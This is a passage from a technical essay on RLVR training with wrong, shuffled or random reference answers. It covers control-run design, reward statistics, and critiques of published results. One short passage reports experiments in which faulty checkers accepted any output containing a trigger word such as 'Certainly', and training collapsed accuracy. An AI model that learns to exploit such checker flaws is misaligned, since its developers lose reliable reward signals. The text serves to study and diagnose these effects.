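Suppose 60% of a model's outputs contain a readable answer. Of all outputs, 30% are correct and another 12% match a wrong label. The match rate is 0.12 and σ is about 0.325, which gives the following advantages.

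| Outputs | Share of all outputs | Advantage under the wrong label | Advantage under the true reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | −0.37 | +1.53 |
| Incorrect, matching the label | 12% | +2.71 | −0.65 |
| Incorrect, readable, no match | 18% | −0.37 | −0.65 |
| No readable answer | 40% | −0.37 | −0.65 |
| All readable outputs, on average | 60% | +0.25 | +0.44 |

The wrong label penalizes correct outputs exactly as much as unreadable ones, but every rewarded output is readable, so readable outputs average +0.25 and unreadable ones −0.37. This gap of 0.62 is more than half the 1.09 gap that the true reference produces. If the model learns from this to finish its solutions and box its answers, and those answers are right as often as before, its accuracy rises from 30% to 50% even though the wrong label has taught it no mathematics.

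The gap also shrinks slowly as matches become rarer. If r is the share of readable outputs, it equals

$$\frac{1}{r}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1-m}}$$

in large groups. At a match rate of 0.02 it is still 0.24.

Once every output is readable, training on the wrong label can't improve the format any further. In the example, the match rate has risen to 0.2 by then and J has fallen to −0.4, so training pushes against correct answers more strongly than it did at the start. Accuracy may therefore rise early in a wrong-label run and fall later, and a single score at the end could miss the rise.

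Cai and colleagues make the general point with a covariance term that J leaves out. This term enters the expected update when the checker's errors depend on an output's style or content as well as its correctness. They tested such a case by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a checker that accepted 20% of incorrect outputs in every format, but rejected 5% of correct outputs in low-risk formats and 45% in formats such as decimals or unboxed answers. J was 0.75 for the low-risk formats and 0.35 for the others, so under Rad and colleagues' theory, learning should be slower. Instead, average accuracy on six mathematics tests fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. When the training corrected for the same checker's error rates, accuracy reached 31.9%, so the rewards contained enough information to learn from.

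An experimenter can look for such features in advance. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues with checkers that wrongly accepted outputs containing a particular trigger. Accuracy ended at 85.6% with a sound checker, 0.6% when the trigger was "python", and 64.3% when it was the opening word "Certainly". The damage tracked how often the starting model produced the trigger, multiplied by the average advantage of outputs containing it. Because advantages average zero, this product is the covariance between the advantage and the presence of the trigger.

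The same product also applies to harmless features. In the example above, it is 0.6 × 0.25, or +0.15, for readability and 0.3 × −0.37, or −0.11, for correctness, so the pull towards readable answers is stronger. Before training, an experimenter who has sampled the starting model can compute the product for boxed answers, short outputs, whole-number answers or the use of code to list what the model might learn from a false reference.

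### References that no output matches

So far the calculation has used averages over many outputs. But GRPO works on one group at a time, and only a group with both matches and misses gives a gradient from the reward. If the G outputs in a group are independent and each matches with probability m, the chance that the group is informative is

$$h(m) = 1 - (1-m)^G - m^G$$

With m = 0.02 and G = 16, about 28% of groups in the shuffled run are informative. With true references, almost every group is informative if the model solves the problem half the time. A batch of 128 such problems would therefore contain about 36 informative groups in the shuffled run and about 128 in the true one. Larger groups help, but at this match rate it takes 35 outputs per problem to make half of the groups informative.

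The informative groups also tend to push less in total. When one output in sixteen matches the false reference, its advantage is 3.87 and each of the others has −0.26. The absolute values of all sixteen advantages sum to 7.7, compared with 16 when half of the outputs match. The push is concentrated on the one matching output, which may have matched only because of an arithmetic error.

Applying h to the average match rate m gives an upper bound on the true share of informative groups, because h is concave (its graph bends downwards). Suppose the average of 0.02 comes from a tenth of the problems matching 20% of the time and the rest never matching. Then only about 10% of the groups are informative, but the formula gives 28%. Shuffled mathematics answers are probably closer to this uneven case, since a reference such as 2 will match now and then and a reference such as 5√3/7 almost never will.

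Counting the informative groups directly is therefore better than using the formula. An experimenter can sample as many outputs per problem as the training groups will contain and score them against the false references. The share of problems with at least one match and at least one miss directly estimates the share of informative groups at the first training step. This doesn't require a separate m for each problem, which sixteen outputs can't estimate precisely, since a problem with no match in sixteen could still have a true match rate as high as 17%. The estimate goes out of date as the model changes, so logging the share during the run is also useful.

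The training software may hide how few informative groups a shuffled run produces. Gupta and Joshi note that DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which every output has the same reward. If the trainer also keeps sampling until the batch is full, a shuffled run will have as many informative groups as a true one, but they will come from the few problems whose false references happen to match some of the outputs.

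### Active and inactive labels

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label inactive if the current model has zero probability of producing it, and active if the probability is above zero. Inactive labels waste the model's outputs because none can match them, while active labels reward the model for a mistake when it produces the wrong answer they specify.

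Under the literal definition, nearly every label is active, because a language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives at least a tiny probability to any short string. In practice, a label counts as active if it is likely to appear in a group, which depends on m and G. The experiments follow this looser sense. For inactive labels, Yang and colleagues used strings that the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they replaced the true answer with one of the incorrect answers the model had just written during training. Such a label always matches at least one output, so it is a harsher treatment than any label fixed in advance.

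They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 competition problems with different shares of wrong labels. The starting model averaged 24.8% on six mathematics tests.

| Share of wrong labels | Average accuracy, inactive labels | Average accuracy, active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% inactive labels, only 80 problems still had true answers, but the model still gained 11.4 points. With 90% active labels, it ended below its starting point. The gains don't fall steadily as the share of inactive labels rises, so a difference of a point or less probably means little, but the 14.5-point gap between inactive and active labels is too large to dismiss.

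J accounts for the drop reasonably well. If a share n of the labels is wrong and active, the average J is

$$(1-n) - n\,\frac{m}{1-p}$$

At n = 0.5 this cannot be negative, because the label can match at most all of the incorrect outputs. At n = 0.9 it is negative whenever the label matches more than a ninth of them. A label taken from the incorrect answers in a group of eight always does, because it matches at least one of at most eight, so its share is at least an eighth.

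Yang and colleagues also tracked accuracy on the training problems, taking the model's most frequent answer to each as its prediction. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy at first rose by similar amounts on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems, but the mislabelled problems later fell behind. They call the early phase "Early Correctness Coherence" and attribute it to shared parameters, through which an update that helps the model solve a correctly labelled problem also helps it solve similar mislabelled ones.

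Their theorem about this phase has three main conditions. The model must initially give the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label. Updates towards correct answers on the two sets of problems must, on average, point in similar directions. The share of wrong labels must stay below a threshold that depends on how strongly training on each set pushes the model.

A control in which every reference is false never meets the last condition, because it has no correctly labelled problems that could improve accuracy on the others. The finding does apply to a control that is only partly false. If a shuffle leaves some references true, they can raise accuracy across the dataset, including on problems whose stored answer is wrong.

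## Choosing the comparison runs and measuring the difference

A shuffled run is hard to interpret on its own. A gain may have nothing to do with the references, and no gain may only mean that too few outputs matched them. Telling these cases apart takes a few more runs from the same starting model.

### Six conditions and their differences

The comparison needs at least the untrained model and five trained versions of it, one each for true references, shuffled references, verified wrong labels, a format reward and a random reward. The table covers every pair of these models.

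| Difference in accuracy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Any trained run − untrained | How far does this reward raise accuracy by itself? |
| True − shuffled | How much accuracy depends on each problem having its own answer? |
| True − wrong labels | How much does it depend on true answers when the model often matches the false ones? |
| True − format | What does checking the answer add to checking that there is one? |
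| True − random | What does an informative reward add to updating the model at all? |
| Shuffled or wrong − format | Does matching a false answer help or hurt, beyond teaching form? |
| Shuffled or wrong − random | Does a false reference teach anything? |
| Wrong labels − shuffled | Does it matter that the false answers are plausible ones? |
| Format − random | Does rewarding readable answers do more than rewarding at random? |

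If the budget covers only three training runs, the best choice is usually to train with true references, a format reward, and whichever type of false reference matches more of the model's outputs. The format run matters because Zhu and Kang found that properly cleaned wrong labels may do no better than a format reward.

### The reference effect and its share of the gain

Let A₀ be the accuracy of the untrained model, A_T the accuracy after training on true references and A_F the accuracy after training on false ones. Then

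$$\text{reference effect} = A_T - A_F, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{A_T - A_F}{A_T - A_0}$$

If training raises a model's score from 40% to 60% with true references and to 52% with shuffled ones, the reference effect is 8 points, or 40% of the 20-point gain. The model gains the other 12 points even with shuffled references.

The reference effect's share of the total gain is often misleading. With a total gain of 2 points and a reference effect of 1 point, the share is 50%, but it would be 67% if the run with true references had scored one point higher and zero if it had scored one point lower. A negative total gain makes the share meaningless. For example, a model that starts at 60% accuracy and ends at 59% with true references and 55% with false ones has a share of −400%, although the true references clearly did better. Even when the total gain is positive, the share exceeds 100% if the false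 references push accuracy below its starting point, so it can't be read as a portion of the gain.

When models score near a test's ceiling, the measured reference effect itself is too small. Two models that score 98% and 97% may be ten points apart on harder questions, so the remedy is a harder test. In every case, researchers should report the effect in points first and add its share of the total gain only when that gain is several times its own uncertainty.

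### What to hold equal

Ideally the true and shuffled runs differ only in the stored answers. They should use the same problems in the same order, the same number of steps, the same number of outputs per problem, and the same length limit, learning rate, clipping threshold and drift penalty.

Prompts need particular care because they can determine whether an uninformative reward raises accuracy. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy on real arithmetic questions rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never exceeded 23% in any evaluation across 32 runs.

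The same study also left a setting unmatched between runs. The loss term that refers to the starting model had a weight of 0 in the true-reward runs and 0.01 in the random-reward runs. As the paper acknowledges, any difference between the runs could partly come from that term.

Runs with the same clipping threshold can still clip at different rates. In the study's newer experiments, only 1,057 of 434,000 steps contained a token whose probability ratio passed the threshold. The experimenter should log the number of such steps for each run, particularly if clipping might explain a gain.

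The evaluation should use the same prompt and answer extractor for every model. Mao and colleagues score each output twice. The strict score requires the answer on a marked line, while the lenient score uses the last number in the output if there is no marked answer. Reporting both helps because better formatting can raise the strict score even when the mathematics hasn't improved.

The experimenter should also choose the checkpoint in advance, normally the last one, because the best score tends to rise with the number of candidates. For the same reason, comparing the best of four true-reward runs with the best of eight random-reward runs favours the random reward.

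### When the shuffled run pays out less often

Runs with the same number of steps usually still differ in how often the model is rewarded. In the earlier example, the shuffled run has 36 informative groups per batch against 128, so it would need about three and a half times as many steps to reach the same total. But with those extra steps, the model would see each problem more often and have longer to drift.

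A third option is to make the true rewards as rare as the false ones. If a share p of outputs is correct and a share m matches the false reference, the program can thin the true rewards by rewarding each correct output with probability m/p, as long as m ≤ p. Both runs then reward a share m of their outputs at the start. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.02, Youden's J is +0.04 for the thinned true reward and −0.04 for the false reference. If the thinned run improves and the shuffled run doesn't, a shortage of rewards can't fully explain the difference. If neither improves, the shuffled result is weak evidence about whether the model needs true answers.

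Comparing runs at equal steps is the sensible default because it shows what would have happened with different answers in the file. The thinned run is worth doing when the shuffled run shows little or no change.

A random reward can have the opposite problem and reward outputs too often. Mao and colleagues used a fair coin and groups of four, so 87.5% of groups were informative, meaning they contained both rewarded and unrewarded outputs. Their checkpoint from the end of pre-training began at 2.5% accuracy. If its sampled outputs were about that accurate, scoring against the true references made at most 10% of groups informative at first, so the random run began with about nine times as many. Setting the coin's probability of reward to the model's starting accuracy on each problem removes most of this mismatch.

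### Permuting rewards within a group

Gwak and Ritter (2026) used another control, which keeps the reward frequency equal by construction, in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained models without stored answers by rewarding outputs that agreed with the majority, and added a small bonus that ranked the agreeing outputs by how the model's uncertainty varied along each one.

When all outputs agree, the majority reward produces no update. Any bonus that varies among the outputs creates one, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny bonus produces advantages of ordinary size. The bonus might therefore help merely by making more groups produce updates. A control run tested this by computing the bonuses as usual and then permuting them among the agreeing outputs in each group. Each group kept the same set of rewards and advantages, but the bonuses no longer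 went to the outputs that had earned them.

Qwen3-1.7B was trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and tested on the same problems with five answers to each. It scored 30.67% without the bonus, 34.00% with permuted bonuses and 35.33% with the real ones. The difference between real and permuted bonuses is two answers out of 150, and the permuted version scored slightly higher on two other tests. Since permuted bonuses also produced most of the improvement, these results do not strongly support the paper's view that the ranking itself helps.

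To adapt this control to verifiable answers, the program scores the outputs against the true reference, then randomly permutes the 0s and 1s within the group before computing advantages. If four of eight outputs for 7 + 5 × 3 reach the correct answer, 22, their four rewards go to four of the eight outputs at random, on average two correct and two incorrect. Every output's expected advantage is therefore zero, whatever its answer or format.

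This control tests whether it matters which output in a group earns the reward. It doesn't test reference binding the way a shuffle does, because the program still uses the true answer to set the number of rewards. Problems that the model always or never solves still produce no update, so the true answers still affect which problems contribute to training.

Permuting the rewards only among outputs with a readable answer is more useful. Unreadable outputs then still earn nothing, and readable outputs keep the average advantage they had under the true reference. In the earlier example, the averages remain +0.44 for readable outputs and −0.65 for unreadable ones. Only the distinction between correct and incorrect readable answers disappears, so subtracting this run's result from the true-reference run's result measures what that distinction contributes, with the format signal held equal.

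The true run and the permuted run give exactly the same number of rewards only while their models perform alike. As the true run improves, it gives more. The experimenter can prevent this by recording how many rewards the true run gave for each group and giving the same number in the permuted run, provided there are enough readable outputs.

### How many runs a difference requires

A reference effect is a difference between training procedures, so the training run is the unit of replication. More test questions make each model's score more precise but don't show what score another training seed would have produced. The intervals in Gwak and Ritter, for instance, are computed by resampling test questions and leave out variation between training seeds.

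That variation can be large. In the random-reward experiment with a mean gain of 26.8 points, the model started at 13.5% and four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. The other four must have averaged close to the starting accuracy, so the standard deviation between runs was about 30 points. Results also vary with true rewards. Four true-reward runs that started from the end of pre-training finished between 61.5% and 90.5%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points.

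If S is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect, the number of runs needed in each condition is roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{S}{d}\right)^2$$

for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The smallest spread in the table comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, who give a standard deviation of 3.6 points, presumably between runs, for ordinary GRPO on simulated household tasks.

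| Case | S | Runs per condition for 10 points | For 5 points | For 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on household tasks | 3.6 | 3 | 9 | 24 |
| True rewards, OLMo-2 at the end of pre-training | 14 | 32 | 126 | 349 |
| Random rewards, OLMo-2 early in mid-training | 30 | 144 | 576 | 1,600 |

The OLMo-2 experiments were probably noisier than most, because each update used only four outputs to a single problem. Larger batches should reduce the spread between runs, but one run per condition still can't support a claim about a three-point difference. An experimenter can estimate the spread from a pilot of four or five runs per condition. The formula underestimates the number of runs needed when it gives fewer than about ten.

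Averages can also hide large differences between runs. Mao and colleagues trained the early mid-training checkpoint 16 times on stored outputs from the older one, again with random rewards. The mean gain was 4.5 points, but the best run climbed from 13.5% to 80.0% and accounted for 4.2 of those points. The other fifteen gained less than half a point on average. A paper should therefore report every run's final accuracy. Rare successes are also easy to miss, since a success rate as high as 37% is compatible with zero successes in eight runs.

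Using the same seeds in both conditions allows a paired test, which flips the signs of the differences in every possible combination. With n pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.125 for four pairs and 0.03 for six. The test therefore needs at least six runs with true references and six with shuffled ones before it can reach the 5% level.

Running extra seeds can't replace testing a second model family, because models respond differently to random rewards. SmolLM2-1.7B improved substantially with true rewards but only weakly with random ones at every checkpoint that Mao and colleagues tested. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3-7B both gained from random rewards, but OLMo-3-7B did so only later in mid-training. A control should include at least one model from outside the model family used for the main result, preferably one known to respond weakly to random rewards.

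### Splitting the true-minus-random difference

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, argues that the gap between true and random rewards mixes two effects. One is the benefit of making the model favour its own most common answer, which raises accuracy when that answer is usually right. The other is the benefit of knowing which answers are correct. To separate them, Gao adds a run that rewards agreement with the majority of the group. With A_R for random rewards and A_M for majority rewards,

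$$A_T - A_0 = (A_R - A_0) + (A_M - A_R) + (A_T - A_M)$$

This is true by arithmetic for any four numbers, so only the estimates are informative. When the model's most common answer was right on 80% of problems, knowing the correct answers accounted for 5% of the true-minus-random difference. When it was right on 20%, that knowledge accounted for 139%, because majority rewards lowered accuracy.

These percentages come from a simulator that describes each problem by a single number, not from training a language model. Random rewards changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points in the simulator, far less than in some of the real OLMo-2 checkpoints. The two "re-audits" of published results are also simulations, with settings meant to resemble Qwen and OLMo or Llama models. The check on a real model, Llama-3.2-1B, involved no training either. It sampled six answers to each of 24 school mathematics problems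 and compared a single answer, the majority answer and the best of the six. Choosing the best of six using the answer key gives an upper limit that a trained model may not reach.

Gao's paper is also internally inconsistent. Under its rule, one component dominates a result if it exceeds 90% of the two combined, ignoring signs. For the weaker simulated model, the components are −0.053 and 0.348, so the larger one makes up 87%, yet the paper calls it dominant.

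The percentages shouldn't be applied to real training runs. The majority-reward run is still worth adding to the six conditions when the starting model is strong, because the difference between the true-reward and majority-reward runs shows what the stored answers add to the model's own consensus.

### A worked case: VeriLogic

In *VeriLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. They translated the problems into Lean 4, a language for formal proofs, and tested the model on 1,700 questions from six datasets. The figures below are averages over the datasets.

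| Condition | Accuracy | Change from untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, on translated problems | 90.00% | |
| Random reward | 91.94% | +1.94 |
| Reward for correct answer and format | 92.70% | +2.70 |

The informative reward beat the random one by 0.76 points, or 28% of the total gain. The other 72% also appeared with random rewards. Because the comparison run used random rewards, the 0.76 points are a true-minus-random difference, not a reference effect. They also include whatever the format reward contributed. The paper's complete system, which adds rewards for parts of the reasoning and repairs failed proofs, reaches 96.53%.

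The difference is about 13 of the 1,700 questions. Sampling of questions alone gives it a standard error of up to about 0.9 points, or somewhat less if the two models tend to miss the same questions, and variation between runs adds more uncertainty. The paper gives one figure per condition. Chen and colleagues call the margin modest but still conclude that rewards aligned with the task contributed to the improvement, which a single pair of runs this close can't establish.

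The rewards weren't matched in how often they made a group informative, either. The random rewards were drawn from the whole interval between 0 and 1, so practically every group of eight was informative. With a model that is already right 90% of the time, rewarding only correct answers would make at most 57% of groups informative. The random-reward control also used only Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B would have left far more room for a difference to show, since it started at 56.50% and gained 4.56 points from the same informative reward.

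The choice of baseline also affects the share. The untrained model scored 80.70% before translation into Lean 4. Using that score as the baseline would count the 9.3 points from translation as part of the training gain and lower the share from 28% to about 6%.

### Reporting template

The main result fits in two sentences:

> Over [n] runs per condition, accuracy rose from [A₀] to [A_T] with true references and to [A_F] with [shuffled / wrong] references. The reference effect was [E] points (95% interval over runs: [low] to [high]). The false references matched [m]% of the starting model's outputs, while the true references matched [p]%. Of the false references, [k]% were still correct.

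The details belong in a table or appendix:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Exact checkpoint, and its accuracy under the same prompt and extractor as the trained models |
| Problems | Number, selection rule, and confirmation that every run used the same set |
| False references | How they were built and checked, and whether they changed between epochs |
| Reward frequency | Share of outputs paid and share of informative groups in each run, at the start and during training |
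| Settings | Steps, group size, prompt, length limit, clipping and drift penalty, with every difference between runs listed |
| Evaluation | Test, number of questions, answers per question, strict and lenient accuracy, and the rule for choosing a checkpoint |
| Individual runs | Seed and final accuracy of each run |
| Share of the gain | The value and its interval, or "omitted" if the total gain is small, negative or near the test's ceiling |
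| Other differences | True − format, false − format and random − untrained, in points |
| Second model family | The same results for at least one other model |

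## What training on wrong or mismatched answers has shown

Published reference effects on MATH-500 range from 5 to 14 points. The experiments used different starting models, false answers and training settings, and any of these can change the result by several points.

### The 24-point gain from wrong labels

The best-known result comes from the first version of *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., June 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. At each step the model wrote 16 outputs for each of 64 problems, and training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

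| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Gain at step 300 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | +28.8 | +29.1 |
| The model's majority answers, right or wrong | +27.0 | +27.1 |
| Wrong labels | +24.2 | +24.1 |
| Random | +15.6 | +21.4 |
| Format | +22.0 | +13.8 |

At the end of training, the reference effect was 29.1 − 24.1 = 5.0 points (25 of the 500 questions), or 17% of the gain. Sampling of questions alone gives this difference a standard error of up to about 2.7 points, so one pair of runs can't measure the effect precisely. The effect was similar halfway through training, though, at 4.6 points.

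The difference between the wrong-label and format-reward runs was much less stable. It grew from 2.2 points at step 150 to 10.3 at step 300 because the format run lost about 8 points, while the wrong-label run gained nothing. The scores at step 150 give little support for the conclusion that rewarding matches to a false answer teaches the model much more than rewarding format does, though the final scores alone would suggest it.

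The random reward in the table was given to half of all outputs. The model also ended up 15 to 20 points higher with other reward probabilities from 0.001 to 0.7, and only a probability of zero left it unchanged. On the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, random rewards took more than 100 steps to help, while every other reward produced a clear gain within 50 steps.

The paper's text also reports gains of 24.1, 21.4 and 13.8 points on AMC, another competition test. These figures are identical to the MATH-500 gains, so they are probably a copying error and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

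On the 30 questions of AIME 2024, true answers added 15.3 points and wrong labels added 10.2. The reference effect was again about 5 points, but here it made up a third of the gain from true answers. The AIME 2025 questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study. On these, true answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so wrong labels added less than half as much as on AIME 2024.

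Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both improved with wrong labels. OLMo2-7B, which started at 9.0%, did not, and a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions got worse. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which started at 36.8%, improved only with informative rewards. For the OLMo and Llama models, the reference effect is close to the whole gain, or larger than the gain where wrong labels made the model worse. Models that had already been through reinforcement learning barely improved with any reward, so they are of little use for this comparison.

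Shao and colleagues revised the paper in February 2026. The new abstract omits the 24.1-point figure for wrong labels without withdrawing it, so anyone who quotes that figure should say that it comes from the 2025 version. The abstract still gives 29.1 points for true answers and 21.4 for random rewards, and Shao and colleagues attribute the 21.4 to GRPO's clipping rule. They still claim that rewards negatively correlated with the correct answer can work. In a plain-language summary for ICML, a machine-learning conference, they also write that scores can rise when the rewards are incorrect, and they recommend such rewards as diagnostic controls.

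### The same labels after cleaning

Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the 12,769 problems left after they removed those whose labels they found to be correct. Training took three passes over the data, about 600 steps. They compared the result with training on true answers and training with a format reward.

The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than the one trained on true answers on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. The AIME gap amounts to six of the 60 questions in the 2024 and 2025 exams. The MATH-500 gap amounts to 45 questions and is more reliable. The model trained on wrong labels also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than the one trained with the format reward, depending on the test. On this evidence, the model learned nothing useful from having its outputs compared with a verified wrong label beyond putting its answer in a box, and the comparison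 may have hurt its performance.

Wrong labels look worse on a second measure, pass@k, which is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It shows how many problems a model can solve at all. With several attempts, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model. The model trained on true answers beat all the others by 4.6 to 16.6 points. Training on wrong labels made the model somewhat more likely to succeed on its first attempt but reduced the range of problems it could solve.

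A shortage of rewards can't explain this result, because the labels were the model's own most common answers and on average earned it about two and a half times as much reward as true answers did. Its outputs also became less varied and shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME after training on wrong answers, compared with 1,343 after training on true ones. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation loop, in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already makes and stops exploring alternatives.

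Bridgewater AIA Labs, which partly funded the research, is also one of Kang's two affiliations.

### Why the gap nearly doubled

Zhu and Kang attribute the earlier 24-point gain mainly to correct labels hidden in the data. But they also changed the training settings, so the MATH-500 gap could have grown from 5.0 points to 9.0 because of the labels or the settings.

| | Shao and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
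|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Original set | Cleaned set |
| Problems and outputs per step | 64 problems, 16 outputs each | 64 problems, 16 outputs each |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Parameter updates per step | 8 | 1 |
| Steps | 300 | About 600 |
| Passes over the wrong labels | About 1.3 | 3 |
| True minus wrong on MATH-500 | 5.0 points | 9.0 points |

Zhu and Kang's results at lower levels of noise give a rough estimate of how much the hidden correct labels raised accuracy. Averaged over the tests, accuracy was 1.5 points below the clean run when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points below when all of them were. If accuracy changes linearly between those two results, correcting 16.4% of the labels would recover about 1.5 points, well short of the four points to be explained. The real relationship may not be linear, and a few correct labels among many wrong ones could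 help more than this estimate suggests.

The length of training may account for some of the rest. The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a crude measure of how far each run could move the model. This product is 0.0012 for Shao and colleagues and 0.003 for Zhu and Kang, who would have passed 0.0012 at about step 240. Their wrong-label run reached its best accuracy at around step 200 and then declined. The two teams may therefore have had similar accuracy curves, with one team stopping near the peak and the other well past it. The earlier calculation also predicts that accuracy will rise and later fall when a wrong label first teaches form.

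The number of updates per step also affects clipping. With a single update, the model being trained is still the one that wrote the outputs, so every probability ratio is 1 and nothing is clipped. When Shao and colleagues prevented clipping in this way, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain. If clipping also contributed to Shao and colleagues' wrong-label result, Zhu and Kang's settings would have removed that contribution regardless of the labels.

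Training on both the original and the cleaned labels under both sets of settings would separate the effect of the labels from that of the settings. Until someone does this, the 5- and 9-point figures are better treated as measurements under different conditions than as an error and its correction. The cleaned-label result is still better evidence about false references, because those labels are much more likely to be false.

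### Random integers, the nearest thing to a shuffle

None of the experiments by Shao and colleagues, Zhu and Kang, or Rahman and colleagues shuffles the true answers among the problems. The closest is Zhu and Kang's run with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as references, because it gives each problem an unrelated reference, as a global shuffle would.

This run ended 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model, depending on the test. Zhu and Kang had stopped it after two passes because accuracy collapsed towards the end of the second pass in their pilot runs. Stopping at a different point could have given a very different result.

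The size of the loss is surprising, because references that no output matches should not change the model. If the 16 outputs to a problem contain four different whole numbers below 1,000, a random label has a 0.4% chance of matching one of them, so a batch of 64 problems yields an informative group about once every four steps. If the dataset was as large as the cleaned one, two passes would contain only about a hundred informative groups.

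A few features of the setup could explain how so few groups did so much harm. Each match gives a very large advantage to one output, which usually contains a mistake. There was no drift penalty to pull the model back. Common optimizers such as Adam scale each update by the size of recent gradients, so a rare gradient after many steps of zeros can move the parameters about as far as a frequent one. The learning rate was also ten times the one Shao and colleagues used. These are guesses, and logging the share of informative groups would test them.

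In a shuffled control, such damage can inflate the reference effect. Suppose a model starts at 50%, reaches 75% with true references and falls to 35% with shuffled ones. The reference effect is 40 points, but at most 25 of those points can come from the true answers. The other 15 are harm done by the false references. Reporting each run's change from the untrained model separates the gain from the harm.

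Training on shuffled answers might go less badly than training on random integers, because outputs would match the shuffled answers more often and the format signal would be stronger. But shuffling would also reward more arithmetic slips that happen to produce a common answer, and the integer run doesn't establish the net effect.

### Replacing only some of the answers

Several experiments corrupt a share of the references and leave the rest true. They seem to disagree about how much corruption RLVR tolerates.

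| Model and training data | False references | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics (Zhu and Kang) | The model's majority answers, verified wrong | 1.5 points below clean data at 10% wrong, 9.8 below at 100%, with a steady decline between |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, mathematics and science (Rahman and colleagues) | The model's most frequent incorrect answer | Close to clean data up to 30% wrong, and still gaining at 70% |
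| Llama, mathematics and science; Qwen, graph puzzles (Rahman and colleagues) | The model's most frequent incorrect answer | Close to clean data up to 30% wrong, and worse from 50% |
| Five models of 32 to 685 billion parameters, database queries (Zhu and Kang) | Human annotation errors in 62% of examples | 5.7 to 12.1 points below corrected data |

At 100% noise, Zhu and Kang report gaps of 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC in the main text, but 8.6, 11.4 and 8.9 in an appendix. These discrepancies are small, but they are as large as some of the effects at low noise levels, and the claim that no level of noise is safe rests partly on differences of a point or two.

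Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Zhu and Kang measure how far a run falls short of training on clean data. When Rahman and colleagues say that Qwen tolerates 70% wrong labels, they mean that the model still improves. Both can be true of the same run. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's model scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with clean data. That loss matters, but the model could still have improved greatly over the untrained one.

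The choice of labels probably accounts for some of the rest. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels are majority answers, so the model initially writes the label more often than the correct answer. Rahman and colleagues also mislabelled problems that the model usually solves, where it writes the correct answer more often than the label. Having the correct answer be more common than the label is one of the conditions in Yang and colleagues' theorem about when correctly labelled problems can raise accuracy on mislabelled ones, and Zhu and Kang's mislabelled problems never meet it because of how their labels were chosen.

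Youden's J also suggests that 70% wrong labels is less extreme than it sounds. At that share, the average J stays positive as long as the wrong labels match fewer than 43% of the incorrect outputs. A model whose mistakes are scattered over many answers will easily meet this condition. J does not explain why Llama deteriorates at 50%, where the average can't be negative. Llama's training rewards on mathematics hardly changed with the share of wrong labels, so it was learning the false answers about as readily as the true ones, which may explain the deterioration.

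A model's earlier training can affect whether it tolerates wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. This model improved during reinforcement learning with 70% wrong labels, while Meta's instruction-tuned version stayed flat or declined. A version given only the fine-tuning did not improve meaningfully at the same noise level. A reported tolerance for wrong labels therefore applies to a particular checkpoint and may not hold for others in the same model family.

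Five modified versions of GRPO did not help either. Zhu and Kang trained them with half the labels wrong, and all five ended 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained on clean data. One was the correction by Cai and colleagues, which had made training work with an unreliable checker. It failed here even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate, because it assumes that errors are random, whereas a wrong label rewards the same mistake every time.

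### How few true answers are enough

A model that still improves when 90% of its training labels are wrong may be learning from the other 10%. Rahman and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on only eight problems, all correctly labeled. It gained 29.7 points on MATH-500 within about 300 steps, and a run on 2,048 problems did no better at the same step across MATH-500 and AMC. If 90% of 2,048 labels are wrong, about 205 are still correct, roughly 25 times the eight that produced this gain.

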